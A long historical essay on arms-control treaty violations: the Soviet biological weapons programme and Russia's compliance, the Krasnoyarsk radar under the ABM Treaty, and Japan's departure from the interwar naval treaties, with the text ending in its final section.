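In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with one of the three military institutes. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States concluded that the outbreak had started at a biological weapons facility, and the Carter and Reagan administrations raised it with Moscow six or seven times. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that the United States was harming the Convention and destroying détente.

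The Soviet explanation persuaded some Western scientists for years. In 1988 Pyotr Burgasov, a former head of the Soviet sanitary service, visited the United States with two colleagues to argue that the outbreak had natural causes. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had invited them. After the Soviet Union ended, Meselson led an investigation in Sverdlovsk. His team reported in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound, a pattern that infected meat could not explain.

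In the early 1980s, the United States had strong grounds for suspicion about one institute. It did not have evidence of a national programme, and the Soviet Union could claim that any anthrax at the site was for vaccines. The US government first formally told Congress of the Soviet violation in January 1984. By then it had also accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use in Asia. Leitenberg says that the Soviet programme never produced such toxins. If he is right, the United States made a false accusation alongside a true one, which must have made the true one easier to dismiss. He and Zilinskas think American intelligence was only a little better in the 1980s than before.

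The first evidence from inside the programme came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British intelligence checked his identity and flew him to England within hours. During months of debriefing, he showed the British and American governments that the programme was large, national and run behind a civilian front. The two governments kept his defection quiet. Zilinskas says a newspaper first identified Pasechnik publicly in 1994, but Chas Bartolome quotes a BBC interview with Pasechnik from January 1993.

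Alibek, who had run one of the largest production plants before becoming Biopreparat's deputy chief, defected in the autumn of 1992. He says he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme. Russia had already admitted to it by then, so his evidence mattered more for showing how much the Russian government was still leaving out than for proving the violation.

Both men came from the civilian side of the programme. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the Soviet Ministry of Defence had yet spoken truthfully about the military side, which was larger and more important. Without Pasechnik, the programme might not have been detected until the Soviet Union collapsed, or later.

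### Private pressure on Gorbachev

By November 1986, three years before Pasechnik defected, the Politburo was discussing the risk that the programme would be exposed. Negotiators were working on a ban on chemical weapons that would include on-site visits, and foreign inspectors might also find evidence of biological weapons. The Politburo drew up an 18-month timetable for destroying the biological stockpiles and the lines that filled the weapons. Gorbachev approved a secret decree in 1987 to scale the programme back.

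The Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, into 1990. They removed the filling machines and destroyed the stockpile between 1989 and 1991, but advanced research continued. The prospect of inspections under a future chemical treaty had brought about this partial disarmament, which the biological treaty had failed to achieve in more than a decade.

Britain and the United States sent Moscow a formal diplomatic protest on 15 May 1990 and said they wanted to settle the matter quietly. Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission drafted a denial, which Alibek took to Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister. Karpov told Alibek he knew "that none of what is written here is true". Earlier that year the foreign ministry had challenged the Ministry of Defence on the subject and then backed down.

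Zaikov sent Gorbachev a three-page memorandum on the programme that month. According to it, the military had twelve biological weapon formulas, and the means to use them, by 1985. The memorandum also contained some false information. Leitenberg says that only four people were supposed to know everything: Gorbachev, Zaikov, the defence minister and the head of the KGB. When American and British leaders asked Gorbachev about the programme, he first said he would find out. He then said there was no such programme, and added that he had heard the Americans had one.

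Gorbachev gave up thousands of missiles and tanks but protected this programme. Leitenberg's best explanation is that Gorbachev was losing control. The Baltic republics were breaking away, the economy was failing, and he had turned for support to the KGB and the military, which also controlled the information he received. The American and British governments did not want to weaken him further by making the programme public. This explanation is more convincing for 1990 and 1991 than for the years before, when Gorbachev was stronger and approved only a gradual reduction.

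The first foreign visits to Biopreparat sites took place in 1991. Soviet officials still lied about what the visitors were seeing.

### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Process

After Boris Yeltsin became the leader of an independent Russia at the end of 1991, he privately told the American and British governments that the Soviet Union had lied to them. In April 1992 he publicly acknowledged that the programme had continued for about twenty years in breach of the Convention, and ordered it closed. Zilinskas dates the announcement to 19 April, while Leitenberg and the State Department date it to 11 April.

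Yeltsin gave people from the weapons establishment the job of carrying out the decision. He made General Anatoly Kuntsevich head of the commission responsible for it, and later promised to dismiss Kuntsevich and three other officials but never did. In 1992 Russia was also supposed to describe the old offensive programme in its annual submission under the Convention, and Leitenberg calls the result a debacle.

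After another scientist defected from Pasechnik's old institute, Britain and the United States demanded a meeting with Russia. In Moscow in September 1992, the three governments signed a statement that began the Trilateral Process. Russia admitted the violation, said that "experimental" production had continued until March 1992, and promised access to military sites. Visits between 1992 and 1994 confirmed what the two Western governments had believed about the programme, but never included the military institutes.

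The agreement had made the visits reciprocal, which gave the Russian military a way to block them. Its negotiators insisted that all sides first agree on rules and definitions, arguing that the lack of them had led the Americans and British to make false accusations. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. When Russian diplomats made concessions, the Ministry of Defence and the Military-Industrial Commission reversed them. President Clinton and his secretary of state raised the matter without success, and in 1996 Yeltsin told Clinton to stop bringing it up.

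Britain had understandably opposed reciprocity from the beginning, since an equal right to inspect let Moscow act as though Britain and the United States were under the same suspicion as Russia, which had admitted cheating. But Russia might not have agreed to any visits on other terms. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin was either never serious or completely incompetent. He also records Yeltsin's complaint that he could not find out what his own officials were doing, which is believable given the secrecy of the programme.

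### Is Russia complying now?

The U.S. State Department (2025) assesses that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating Articles I and II of the Biological Weapons Convention. It says Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. It points to expensive renovations, which continued in 2024, at the former military virus institute in Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad), and says Russia has never declared any of its military biological sites in the annual information exchange. The two governments held no talks on the subject in 2024, but the United States imposed new sanctions, most recently that May.

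The State Department had made much the same charge twenty years earlier, as Arms Control Today (2005) reported. The public evidence shows that Russia is secretive and is rebuilding the site, but not what happens inside. An institute that works on dangerous viruses for defence would also need modern buildings. The State Department may have better evidence that it keeps classified. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who had no access to such material, wrote in 2012 that Russia might retain parts of an offensive programme, but also that things might be "better than might be feared".

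Outsiders are now less likely to learn the truth from insiders. Russians who reveal details of the old programme can go to prison. The government has also withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and, FAS notes, officially maintains that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme. In 2021 a foreign ministry spokeswoman dismissed that year's American findings as "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

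Russia has made accusations of its own. In *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, General Alexey Rtishchev claims that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine were developing components of biological weapons. His main argument is that the germs they kept did not match Ukraine's current health problems. That would not establish a violation, because the Convention permits research on dangerous germs for peaceful purposes. Ukraine denies the charge, and the United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information about any such violation. The Security Council rejected a Russian resolution to set up an investigation in November 2022, but Moscow has continued to complain, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*.

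States have tried to improve how the Convention settles such disputes. Government experts studied possible verification measures from 1991 to 1994, and negotiators then spent six years on a protocol that would have added them. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the negotiations collapsed. Leitenberg blames the United States for destroying the chance of verification. It is uncertain whether the protocol would have exposed a programme like the Soviet one, given how easily the Russian military had obstructed the trilateral visits.

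A working group of the parties has since taken up compliance and verification again, as one of seven topics on which it must report to a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). After its session in August 2026, the group had five negotiating days left. It had made the clearest progress on a body to review advances in science and technology, but delegates remained deeply divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials. Kazakhstan (2024) proposed an international agency for biological safety that could help with investigations. The Security Council would still decide whether to open an investigation, so Russia and the other permanent members could still veto it.

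## Why did the missile-defence treaty survive the Krasnoyarsk radar?

In July 1983, American analysts looking at satellite photographs of central Siberia found a half-built radar where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Unlike the Soviet germ weapons programme, which was hidden behind a pharmaceutical organisation, the 86-metre-high building could not be concealed, so the United States did not need a defector to prove the violation. The two governments argued about the radar for six years before the Soviet Union admitted that it was illegal and demolished it. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

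### Why the treaty limited where radars could stand

A missile defence needs radars to find and track incoming warheads and guide interceptors to them. But a country without a missile defence also wants radars to warn it of an attack. The negotiators of the ABM Treaty wanted to allow warning radars without letting either side build the beginnings of a national missile defence.

The negotiators concentrated on large radars because these take years to build. Nitze and Timbie explain in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a September 1988 memorandum to the American secretary of state, that both sides recognised this in 1972. A country that already had the radars could add interceptors fairly quickly, but one without them would first need years of visible construction, which would give its rival time to respond.

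Article VI(b) requires new early-warning radars to stand on the border and face outward, so that they can detect approaching missiles but not track them once they have passed overhead towards targets inland. A radar in the interior can keep tracking the missiles, which makes it more useful for guiding a defence.

A supplement to the treaty, Agreed Statement F, covered large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, President Reagan's instructions to American negotiators in August 1988, lists the five permitted uses. Three were allowed only in particular places: the permitted missile-defence sites, the agreed test ranges and, for early warning, the edge of the country. The other two, tracking objects in space and checking compliance with treaties, were allowed anywhere.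 A government that wanted a warning radar inland could therefore claim it was for tracking satellites.

### A cheaper site than the Arctic

The radar stood at Abalakovo, near Yeniseysk and north of Krasnoyarsk. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) puts it about 760 kilometres from the nearest border. It faced north-east, so its beam would have crossed some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory before reaching the border. The transmitter and receiver were in separate buildings 840 metres apart.

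The Krasnoyarsk radar was part of a larger early-warning network. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), the Soviet government approved a plan in September 1979 to finish two new warning radars, at Pechora in the north and Gabala in Azerbaijan, and to build several more of the same family. The Krasnoyarsk radar was meant to cover the north-east, the last large gap in the system.

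A legal radar for that direction would have had to stand in the far north or east. Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet arms control experts, described the choice in a book quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). One legal option was Norilsk, in the Arctic, which had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. After much internal debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk. "The economic rationale proved the determining factor in making this choice," Savelyev and Detinov wrote. Mind.ua's *Stopping Missiles in the Air* adds that planners rejected a site near Yakutsk because building at Pechora had shown them how hard such work was. Podvig records that the radars at Pechora and Gabala both entered service five years late.

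Savelyev and Detinov were insiders explaining an embarrassing decision afterwards, and saving money is a more innocent motive than preparing a national missile defence. A reference note from the time, found in the papers of Vitaly Katayev, supports part of their account. Katayev, who worked on arms policy for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote on 24 December 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced into the country to cover the north-eastern missile threat (Katayev, 1986). He added that the Soviet side had repeatedly told the Americans that the radar was for monitoring space, and that the Americans disputed this. He did not mention cost. His note is good evidence that the radar was for early warning and that officials knew it was illegal, but the explanation of why they chose the site depends on later testimony.

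If that testimony is right, the Soviet Union broke the treaty to save on construction, a much smaller gain than the lasting advantage it may have hoped for from biological weapons. It cannot have expected to keep the radar secret. *View from Russia* (Savelyev and Detinov, 1993) says that the leaders had no idea of the repercussions. The leaders probably expected the United States to see the radar, hear the explanation that it was for tracking objects in space, and do little, in which case detection alone would not have hurt them.

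### How satellites found it

When analysts first saw the transmitter, builders had covered about three-quarters of its face with antenna modules. Cloud hid the receiver building in the same picture. The National Photographic Interpretation Center compared the radar with similar ones at Pechora and Sary-Shagan, whose construction analysts had followed from near the beginning. It judged that work had been under way for two to two and a half years, so it began around the first half of 1981.

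The United States may have taken so long to notice the radar because analysts expected new warning radars to be on the border and were not examining the area around the site closely. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, published in 1985, instead blames cloudy weather and the long Arctic night. Neither explanation is quite satisfactory, because the site is at 58 degrees north, well south of the Arctic Circle, and cloud is unlikely to have covered it through two whole summers. The radar was also large enough to see, since the satellites could make out objects a few inches across.

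The radar was still detected far sooner than the biological programme, which stayed hidden for about fifteen years. More importantly, it was detected before it could be finished. American estimates had it starting work in 1987 or 1988. The treaty's negotiators had chosen to limit something slow to build, so the United States had several years to object before the Soviet Union could gain anything from the violation.

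### The space-tracking story

The United States first raised the radar in the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes the exchange, drawing on a leaked secret report. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet Union to stop construction until the two sides had settled the matter. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track objects in space, including Soviet manned spacecraft during flight and landing.

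Ellis replied that a radar in that position could not observe the launch, entry into orbit or landing of current Soviet manned spacecraft. It also closely resembled radars that the Soviet Union had identified as early-warning radars. In 1988 the State Department added that the antenna was set to search the horizon, where missiles first appear, and that few satellites in medium or high orbits would pass through its view.

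There was some truth in the Soviet claim that the radar was for tracking satellites. Soviet planners had also assigned their warning radars to track satellites, according to Podvig, and the Americans accepted that the Krasnoyarsk radar might track some. But the treaty would have meant little if every warning radar that could also detect a satellite had counted as a space-tracking radar.

The story convinced few people in the West. Even strong supporters of arms control publicly rejected it, including Robert McNamara, George Kennan and the treaty's US negotiator, Gerard Smith. By contrast, some Western scientists had for years defended the Soviet explanation of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. The radar was easier to judge because anyone could compare its position on a map with the wording of Article VI.

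### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet Union accused the United States of breaking the same rule. The United States had replaced an old warning radar at Thule in Greenland with a large phased-array one, and was doing the same at Fylingdales in England. Neither site is on the edge of American territory.

The National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* is a memorandum that six senior Soviet officials signed on 21 November 1987. Among them were Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, and Lev Zaikov, who also knew about the biological programme. They argued that the treaty forbade phased-array warning radars outside a country's own territory, and that the new American ones were similar to missile-defence radars. They listed a Soviet proposal to mothball all three radars and have both sides drop their charges. As a last resort, they suggested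 dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years.

The State Department defended the radars at Thule and Fylingdales by arguing that Article VI(b) restricts only radars deployed "in the future", meaning after 1972. Both sites had warning radars before then, and the treaty did not prohibit modernising them. The Soviet Union had claimed the same right to replace its own ageing warning radars.

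The American argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Article VI(b) refers to radars, not sites, and the United States was putting new and more capable radars at old sites. It relied on the fact that the treaty had no rule about replacements. Still, the American radars in Greenland and England differed from Krasnoyarsk in what mattered most to the negotiators of 1972. They were badly placed to guide a defence of the American interior, and both sides had known about the sites when they signed. The United States refused to trade them for Krasnoyarsk.

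### Was it the start of a national missile defence?

American officials agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about how dangerous it was. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said that such radars "constitute the foundation for any system of territorial defense" (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*). On this view, it was a battle-management radar, which would track incoming warheads and direct interceptors towards them.

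In 1988 twenty senators, including Bob Dole and John McCain, made the argument to Reagan in a letter. They claimed that the radar would have about ten times the power of each radar in the national missile defence the United States planned in 1969. It was near important Soviet missile bases, which a defence might protect. The Soviet Union had also given up at least six minutes of warning by putting the radar inland, which seemed strange if its purpose was warning.

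The CIA was less sure. Robert Gates, then its deputy director for intelligence, told Congress that large fixed radars were vulnerable to direct attack and that nuclear explosions might disrupt their signals. He added that analysts disagreed about whether this one suited missile defence. His colleague Lawrence Gershwin said the radar could pass tracking data to other radars that guided interceptors, but that this did not prove the Soviet Union intended to build a nationwide system.

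The design gives some clues. The table compares the antenna tilts reported by the National Photographic Interpretation Center with the wavelengths Podvig gives for each type.

| Soviet radar | Main purpose | Antenna tilt | Wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | Disputed | 20° | 1.5–2 m |
| Hen House, warning type | Early warning | 20° | 1.5–2 m |
| Hen House, space type | Satellite tracking | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80° in combination | 1.5–2 m |
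| Dog House and Cat House, near Moscow | Missile-defence battle management | 25° | About 0.1 m |
| Pill Box, at Pushkino near Moscow | Guiding interceptors | 30° | About 0.01 m |

The difference between a tilt of 20 degrees and one of 25 is small. The difference in wavelength is better evidence of the radar's purpose, because longer waves give less precise tracking and nuclear explosions black them out more easily. Soviet engineers used much shorter waves in the radars they certainly built for missile defence.

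The six lost minutes are also consistent with a wish to save money. The missiles most likely to come from the north-east were American Trident I missiles on submarines in the Pacific. Podvig points out that these could not destroy hardened military targets, so they were unlikely to be used in a disarming first strike. Soviet planners may have wanted to close the gap in radar coverage without caring much about losing a few minutes.

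Those who believed the Soviet Union planned a nationwide defence also cited evidence other than the radar. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* cited high-altitude tests of anti-aircraft missiles as evidence that Moscow had decided to subvert the treaty soon after signing it. The Reagan administration pointed to those missiles, to quickly reloadable launchers and to parts of two smaller radars at Gomel, in Belarus, which it called a second violation. It argued that together these activities suggested that the Soviet Union "may be preparing" a national defence. But each could have a more limited explanation, and combining doubtful items does not make any of them more certain. The US government's own legal view, repeated to its negotiators in 1988, was that a state could not break the treaty's general ban on national defences without also breaking one of its specific rules.

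Later evidence suggests that the Krasnoyarsk installation was an early-warning radar built in the wrong place. Katayev described it that way in an internal note, and it fits the warning network that the Soviet government approved in 1979. But the rule in Article VI applied regardless of Soviet intentions, and a finished radar would have shortened the time a later Soviet government would have needed to build a national defence. The United States therefore had good reason to demand its removal.

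### Why Washington stayed in the treaty

The Reagan administration was divided over how to respond. In 1985 Pentagon officials wanted "offsetting violations", while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to make new agreements conditional on settling the old charges. The Los Angeles Times reported that the agency's director, Kenneth Adelman, acknowledged that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security.

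By the summer of 1988, the Reagan administration was deciding whether to declare the radar a material breach, the legal ground for suspending or ending the treaty. Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, put the choice to him in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. Most of the government's experts thought the radar was a material breach, because the ban on such radars was essential to the treaty and the construction had already reduced the warning time that the ban protected.

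But no agency had asked to suspend any part of the treaty, and the government had no military response in mind that the treaty prevented. Officials who opposed a declaration thought that making one and then doing nothing would look weak. They also feared that Congress would suspect a plan to abandon the treaty and pass laws to prevent it, which might restrict the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile-defence research programme. Congress was already wary because the administration had announced a "broad" interpretation of the treaty in 1985 that would have allowed more testing of new defences. The Senate resisted that interpretation, as Podvig (2000) recounts in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*.

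American withdrawal would also have let the Soviet Union finish the radar legally. The Soviet Union already had a working missile defence around Moscow, while SDI was still a research programme with nothing ready to deploy. For the moment, the United States could do the research it wanted within the treaty and would lose little by staying.

Reagan chose not to declare a material breach. His negotiators were to warn that the United States would have to consider declaring one. They were also to state that it kept all its legal rights, so that staying in the treaty would not count as accepting the breach.

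Instead, the administration said it would not sign what became START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted that treaty, and he also wanted to keep the ABM Treaty because it limited SDI. Soviet negotiators had been willing to cut their long-range weapons if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for a time. According to Nazarkin (2021), they first asked for fifteen to twenty years and came down to ten at the Reykjavik summit of 1986. The radar gave American opponents of the ABM Treaty their best argument, so keeping the radar endangered a treaty the Soviet Union needed.

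### How the Soviet Union gave it up

The two sides met in Geneva in August 1988 for a regular review of the treaty, and the Soviet diplomat Viktor Karpov had lunch with the American delegate, William Burns. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Karpov conceded the radar was in the wrong location. He suggested fitting baffles to narrow its beam, so that it could only track objects in space, and letting American inspectors confirm the change. He explained that the radar had been expensive and that Moscow wanted to use it if possible. A few days later he proposed that the two countries run it together. He also said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it.

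Burns refused these offers, because even a modified or jointly run radar would leave the large structures in place. A future Soviet government could convert them back in much less time than it would need to build new ones. Nitze and Timbie wanted both antennas and their buildings destroyed, but would let the power supply and other support structures remain. The review ended without an agreement or a joint statement.

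In September 1989 Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar. The Soviet Union no longer asked for an American promise about the ABM Treaty in return. Shevardnadze said that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money.

The following month Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had been an open violation. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that he said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station". That explanation was too favourable to him and his colleagues, because Katayev had identified the violation almost three years earlier, and Shevardnadze himself had signed the 1987 memorandum that offered to trade the radar away.

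Demolition of the radar began in 1990. Some Soviet citizens resented it, and The Black Vault reproduces a letter complaining of people taking a sledgehammer to the fatherland. The two governments signed START in 1991, and the Soviet Union added a statement that START would remain viable only if both sides kept to the ABM Treaty.

The gap in the north-east stayed open for years. By 2017 the ABM Treaty no longer restricted where Russia could put its radars, and Sputnik (2017) reported that a new early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk was running in test mode.

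## Why did Japan leave the naval treaties?

Japan mostly observed the naval treaties before leaving them, whereas the Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty but wanted to keep it. In 1934 Japan's admirals rejected the same battleship ratio that a Japanese navy minister had accepted in 1922, so the terms alone cannot explain the decision to leave.

### What the two treaties limited

Article IV of the Washington Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 10:10:6. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had separate total limits of 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 tons for Japan. The treaty limited other warships, such as cruisers, destroyers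 and submarines, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a navy could have.

In Article XIX (text held by the National Library of New Zealand), the United States, the British Empire and Japan also agreed not to change their fortifications and naval bases in the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and several of Japan's outlying islands. The agreement did not cover Hawaii or Singapore.

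The London Treaty of 1930 limited the tonnage of smaller ships in the three largest navies. Article 1 also barred all five powers from starting replacement battleships between 1931 and 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The table gives the limits from Article 16, in tons.

| Ship type | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
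|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

An escalator clause let a party exceed these ceilings if construction by a state outside them threatened its security.

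### Why did the navy want 70 per cent?

In a chapter of *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), the historian Sadao Asada traces the Japanese navy's demand to 1907. The navy's planners expected a war with the United States to begin with Japan capturing the American base in the Philippines. The American fleet would then cross the Pacific, and the Japanese fleet would meet it in one decisive battle.

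Japan's planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. They therefore thought Japan would be safe if the American fleet was less than 1.5 times as strong as its own. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong at a ratio of 10:7, and 1.67 times as strong at 10:6. On this reasoning, the difference between the two ratios would decide who won.

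The break-even point is 1 divided by 1.5, or 66.7 per cent, so 70 per cent included a small safety margin. By this rule, Japan needed at least 350,000 tons of capital ships under the Washington ceilings. Its own ceiling was 315,000 tons, one battleship short.

American planners used nearly the same rule. In October 1920 Japan obtained a confidential American war plan. From this and other intelligence, the Japanese naval staff concluded that the United States thought it needed a superiority of at least three to two. Vice-Admiral Kanji Kato took the similarity between the two navies' estimates as proof that the calculation was sound. But it also meant that no ratio could satisfy both navies, because any American fleet strong enough to relieve the Philippines would also be strong enough to defeat Japan near its own coast.

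The freeze on fortifications made a compromise possible. Without developed bases west of Hawaii, an American fleet would arrive short of fuel and in need of repairs. For example, if it lost a tenth of its strength in the crossing, its advantage would fall from 1.67 to 1.5. The Japanese navy minister, Admiral Tomosaburo Kato (no relation to Kanji), considered the bases more important than haggling over the ratio, and accepted 60 per cent in return for the freeze.

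The two Katos agreed that the United States had far more industry than Japan, but drew opposite conclusions. Tomosaburo told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. He saw avoiding war with America through diplomacy as the essence of national defence. Kanji argued that Japan needed a larger fleet in peacetime because the United States could quickly turn its wealth into warships once fighting began. He may have been right about what a war would require, but he had no answer to the problem that, without a treaty, the Americans could outbuild Japan in peacetime too.

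Strategy was only part of the reason for the 70 per cent doctrine. In 1907 the United States was what Asada calls a "budgetary enemy", a convenient standard the navy could use to justify asking for more ships. By the 1920s war games and repetition had turned the figure into what he describes as an obsession.

### The race moves to other ships

The Washington Treaty capped battleships, so the navies competed in the types of ship it had left open. The most obvious was the cruiser of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed. In 1925 the head of the American navy, Admiral Edward Eberle, recommended building such cruisers, developing longer-range submarines and relying more on carrier aircraft, partly to make up for the bases he could not fortify. Congress authorised eight cruisers but paid for only two, according to a history by Roger Dingman published by the U.S. Naval Institute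 in 2010. The Japanese navy also spent money on better ships and on areas the treaty did not cover.

In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, Ernest May recalls that the political scientist Hedley Bull warned Cold War negotiators against covering only intercontinental missiles. Bull argued that the limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines, and that a missile deal might similarly stimulate work on other weapons. The treaty capped carriers but left plenty of room for growth, and it did not limit the number of aircraft. The treaty was not the only cause, though. German submarines had devastated British shipping in the First World War, and navies would have studied the new weapons anyway.

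The three powers met at Geneva in 1927 to try to limit the types of ship that the Washington Treaty had left out. The conference failed mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. The London Treaty succeeded three years later, but it set a Japanese ratio for every type of ship, which reopened the argument over 70 per cent. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the system was vulnerable because it did not cover every region or every technology. That is a fair criticism of the Washington Treaty, but it explains less about Japan's exit, which came after the London Treaty had covered most of those ships.

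### The Treaty Faction and the Fleet Faction

At Washington, Tomosaburo Kato overruled his subordinates. Kanji Kato tried to bypass him by cabling his objections to the naval staff in Tokyo, but Tomosaburo had already secured the approval of the government and the navy's most revered admiral. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, people saw Kanji in tears, shouting that war with America had begun.

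Tomosaburo became prime minister in 1922 and died the next year. His followers, the Treaty Faction, were mostly in the Navy Ministry, which handled budgets and answered to the cabinet. Kanji's followers, the Fleet Faction, were strongest in the Naval General Staff, which planned operations. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes how General Staff officers increasingly opposed the ministry's policy in the 1920s.

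For most of the 1920s, the Treaty Faction had more influence than the Fleet Faction. According to *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025), armaments fell from 47.8 per cent of government spending in 1920 to 28.4 per cent in 1930. A navy research committee reported in 1928 that most officers thought the Washington system had benefited Japan. But the Fleet Faction still had some power. In 1923 the government revised its national defence policy, dropping Tomosaburo's principle of avoiding war with the United States.

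In November 1929 the cabinet of Osachi Hamaguchi settled its demands for the London conference. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* lists them as 70 per cent of American tonnage in smaller ships overall, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. Japan got almost exactly the overall ratio it wanted, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers and 52,700 tons of submarines. To make the terms easier for Japan to accept, the American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Tsuneo Matsudaira agreed that the United States would not complete its last heavy cruiser until 1938, so Japan would still have 72.2 per cent of American tonnage in that type in 1935.

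Kanji Kato, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, opposed the compromise. Hamaguchi replied that refusing it could start an arms race that Japan would lose. He obtained Emperor Hirohito's support, and Japan signed on 22 April 1930.

The treaty's opponents in the navy then shifted their argument from the ratio to the constitution. The emperor held the right of supreme command over the armed forces, and they claimed that the cabinet had infringed it by signing against the advice of the chief of the naval staff. If the claim had succeeded, no cabinet could have limited the fleet without the staff's consent. The Seiyukai, the main opposition party, joined the attack even though its success would have weakened any future Seiyukai cabinet. Public opinion and Kinmochi Saionji, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the throne, helped Hamaguchi win. Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October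 1930.

Six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died after months of illness. Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* calls the London Treaty a major factor in tipping the balance in Japan towards the militarists. The treaty gave its opponents a cause, but they did not yet have broad public support. That June a cheering crowd had met the returning negotiators at Tokyo station, and most newspapers had supported them.

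### From Manchuria to the purge

The Depression reached Japan in 1930 and 1931, and much of the public blamed the politicians who had cut spending and cooperated with the West. On 18 September 1931 the army attacked in Manchuria. In 1932 members of an ultranationalist society murdered Junnosuke Inoue, a former finance minister. On 15 May that year, young naval officers and army cadets killed the prime minister, Tsuyoshi Inukai. The courts gave the officers light sentences, and many Japanese treated them as heroes.

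The murders shifted power within the navy. Vice-Admiral Sankichi Takahashi, a confidant of Kanji Kato on the General Staff, argued that the navy had to placate its angry young officers, and used this argument to take authority from the ministry. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Mineo Osumi, forced out the moderate senior officers in what historians call the Osumi Purge. By the time the cabinet had to decide about the treaties, hardly any senior naval officers remained who would tell it that Japan could accept them.

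In September 1933 Osumi told an American journalist that Japan would demand new ratios at the next conference. At talks in London in October 1934, Japan asked for a "common upper limit", meaning the same maximum for all three navies. Matsudaira, the ambassador who had negotiated the 1930 compromise, now said that even a promise not to build up to the maximum would be "a disguised continuance of the ratio system".

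Japan gave notice in December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the Washington Treaty at the close of 1936. The second London conference opened in December 1935. The other powers still rejected parity, and Japan's delegation left on 15 January 1936. "We don't think the result of our withdrawal will mean a building race," its spokesman said, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Japan Withdraws* (1936). The treaties remained in force for almost another year.

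### Which explanation fits best?

The navy's strategic calculation explains why many officers disliked the treaties, but not why Japan left when it did. The 10:6 ratio in battleships had not changed since 1922, and Japan had gained ground in smaller ships. Its planners held that 70 per cent was enough for a safe defence, so if the government had wanted only that, it could have asked for 70 per cent in battleships and heavy cruisers. Instead it demanded parity, which the other two powers were almost certain to refuse.

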